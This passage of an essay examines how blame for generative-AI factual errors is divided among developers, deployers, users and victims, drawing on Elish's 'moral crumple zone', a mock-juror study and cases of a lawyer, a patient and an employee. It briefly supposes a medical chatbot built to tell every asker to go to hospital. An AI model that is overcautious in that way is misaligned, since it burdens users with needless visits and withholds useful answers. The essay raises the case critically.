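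One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was escaping. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made a mistake, but they were using instruments that somebody else had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

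The closest parallel with chatbots comes from aviation. As Elish explains, certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is formally at fault. Terms of use that offer no warranty and require users to evaluate every output have a similar effect. If a user fails to catch a false answer, only the user has broken the terms.

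Unlike a pilot with seconds to react, a lawyer who files invented cases has had days to check them in a database and could have chosen not to file. Calling that lawyer a crumple zone would make the term too broad. Elish says that not every automated system produces one. For example, in the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault.

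Someone can also deserve blame and still receive too much of it. A court's fine against a lawyer who cites invented cases can be entirely fair, but the court has no reason to ask how often the research tool invents them. The tool may go on inventing cases for other lawyers, so somebody else has to check it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when they cannot assign it to an AI. They gave 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI. In one story, a scam using a cloned voice and a fake kidnapping succeeded partly because the victim failed to verify it. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal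 person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

In between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, respondents then moved some of that blame to the user or the victim. The range is wide because the result depends on how one calculates the shift. Shares have to total 100%, so a respondent who scales up the shares of everyone who remains will raise the user's share without thinking any worse of the user. Respondents also answered the survey individually, without deliberating as a real jury would.

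Small shifts in fault can matter a great deal to a victim. Suppose somebody loses $100,000 and a juror moves ten percentage points of fault from the AI to the victim, who previously had none. Most American states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, so the victim would recover $90,000. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

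### Whether the word "hallucination" shifts the blame

Susanne Förster and Yarden Skop, who study how people talk about AI, argue that technology companies use the word "hallucination" to make models seem human and to deflect responsibility for false output. United Nations University likewise says the word shifts blame from companies to a machine that has no feelings. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the metaphor partly because chatbots produce text without checking whether it is true. Hallucinating is a temporary failure of a person's normal connection to reality, but a chatbot produces true and false answers by the same process.

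The argument holds only if the word makes people see the model as an agent and seeing it that way makes them blame the company less. There is some evidence for the second claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. That experiment compared whole descriptions, so it can't show what effect a single familiar word has.

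The word "hallucination" has not protected anyone in court. American judges write about hallucinated cases and fine the lawyers who cite them. Critics of AI companies use the word as often as the companies do, and developers publish embarrassing hallucination rates for their own models. Any effect the word has is more likely to be on public opinion, since the public has less time than a court to ask who trained the model.

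Anna Mills and Nate Angell suggest replacing "hallucination" with "AI mirage", which moves attention from a supposed disorder in the machine to the misleading appearance that the user sees. But because a mirage has no maker, the term suggests that nobody produced the error and that users who believe it are mostly to blame. "Factual error" is plainer and implies less about who is responsible.

### A lawyer, a patient and an employee

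The argument for holding users responsible applies almost perfectly to a lawyer with a case database. The lawyer chose the tool, knows what the brief is for, can look up every case, and owes care to a client who never agreed to the risk. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) holds users responsible for presenting inadequately verified output as authoritative, which a lawyer does by signing a brief without checking its cases. The arguments from control and cost add a duty for the company that sells the research tool. A company that advertises to lawyers knows that they will cite what it gives them, and it can confirm that a case exists far more cheaply than they can. If it fails to do so, the lawyer still has to check, but has a reasonable complaint against the company.

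A patient might ask a chatbot on a Saturday whether a sudden, severe headache can wait until Monday. The argument for holding users responsible depends on users knowing the stakes, and this patient is asking because they don't. A medical website would list both harmless and deadly causes, and the patient lacks the expertise to choose between them. If they decide not to rely on the chatbot's answer, they must either go to hospital, perhaps for nothing, or wait and hope the headache is harmless.

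When a patient asks a model about symptoms, the developer should carry much more of the responsibility. The same warning signs come up in a great many conversations, so teaching a model once to recognise them would help many people. The patient is still responsible for describing the symptoms honestly, because nobody else can.

A strict duty on the developer could lead to a model that tells everyone to go to hospital. If five of 1,000 people who ask have an emergency, telling them all to go would catch all five but cause 995 unnecessary visits. It would be more sensible to hold the developer to the standard of a competent nurse on a telephone advice line, who is allowed to be wrong sometimes but not to ignore a textbook warning sign.

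The employee with a 200-page AI report is the hardest case of the three. If each page has five details worth checking and each check takes three minutes, a full check would take 50 hours. If the report is due in eight working hours, the employee can check at most 160 of the 1,000 details.

Like the lawyer, this employee is skilled and has access to the sources, but a manager chose the tool, the length of the report and the deadline. Refusing to rely on the report may mean refusing to do the job. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a participant described accountability as something that would "still remain with me" after AI had contributed. The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company said that "someone has to check factual". An executive can choose who checks and delay the report until they have finished, which an employee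 usually can't do.

Under the ability argument, most of the duty therefore falls on the employer, who could extend the deadline, ask for 20 pages instead, or knowingly accept the risk. The employee should check the details that would do the most harm if they were false, and tell the manager which parts nobody has checked. If the manager sends out the report anyway and blames the employee for an error on page 143, the employee becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

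### Shared responsibility

Since each party can prevent errors that the others can't, most writers favour sharing the responsibility in some way. Shao notes in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that earlier research on misinformation found no single point of intervention sufficient, and expects the same for AI. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* says developers should build robust systems that disclose their limits, and users should question evidence that contradicts what they hoped to hear.

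Terms that describe responsibility as shared can still leave nearly all of it with one side. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a clause headed "Shared Responsibility" in the business terms of GitHub, a platform for storing and writing code. In the clause, GitHub accepts responsibility for its own commitments in the terms and makes the customer "solely responsible" for any application or agent the customer creates with the AI services.

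Even a fair division of responsibility has a drawback, because each side may check less carefully when it knows that the other is checking. Suppose one careful checker catches 80% of errors. Two equally careful and independent checkers would miss only 4%. If each relaxes and catches only half, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss. Some of the sanctioned lawyers did much the same when, as local counsel, they signed briefs assuming that the visiting lawyer had read the cases.

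The best way to keep developers and users from blaming each other is to give them different tasks. If the maker of a legal research tool must confirm that every cited case exists, and the lawyer must confirm that each case supports the argument, neither can blame the other for its own failures. This works less well when the tasks overlap, and a lawyer who never checks whether cases exist will miss any fake ones the tool lets through.

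The duty could instead depend on the stakes and the user's expertise. A doctor would owe more care than a patient who received the same answer, and a court filing would need more checking than a pub quiz. This fits the three cases well, but it could reward ignorance, because someone who learns more about AI or medicine takes on a heavier duty. The law of negligence has a workable solution, which is to judge people by what someone in their role ought to know. A practising lawyer would then gain nothing from not knowing that AI can invent cases. The duty would probably have to stay light for private individuals, who have no such role.

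Duties that vary with the stakes also require the developer to know what the stakes are. A company that sells a medical chatbot can assume they are high, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot often cannot tell whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a novelist or a nurse unless the user says so.

A person harmed by generative AI may have to work out which party failed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, as a narrow exception to the usual rules. The victim could then collect the full compensation from any one of them. If a user who caused most of a $100,000 loss has no money, the company that deployed the system would have to pay even if its share of the fault was small.

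That is hard on a company with 1% of the fault, and it might discourage some firms from offering useful services. But developers and deployers can agree in advance by contract how to divide such payments, while a person who has never heard of either company has no chance to make such an agreement.
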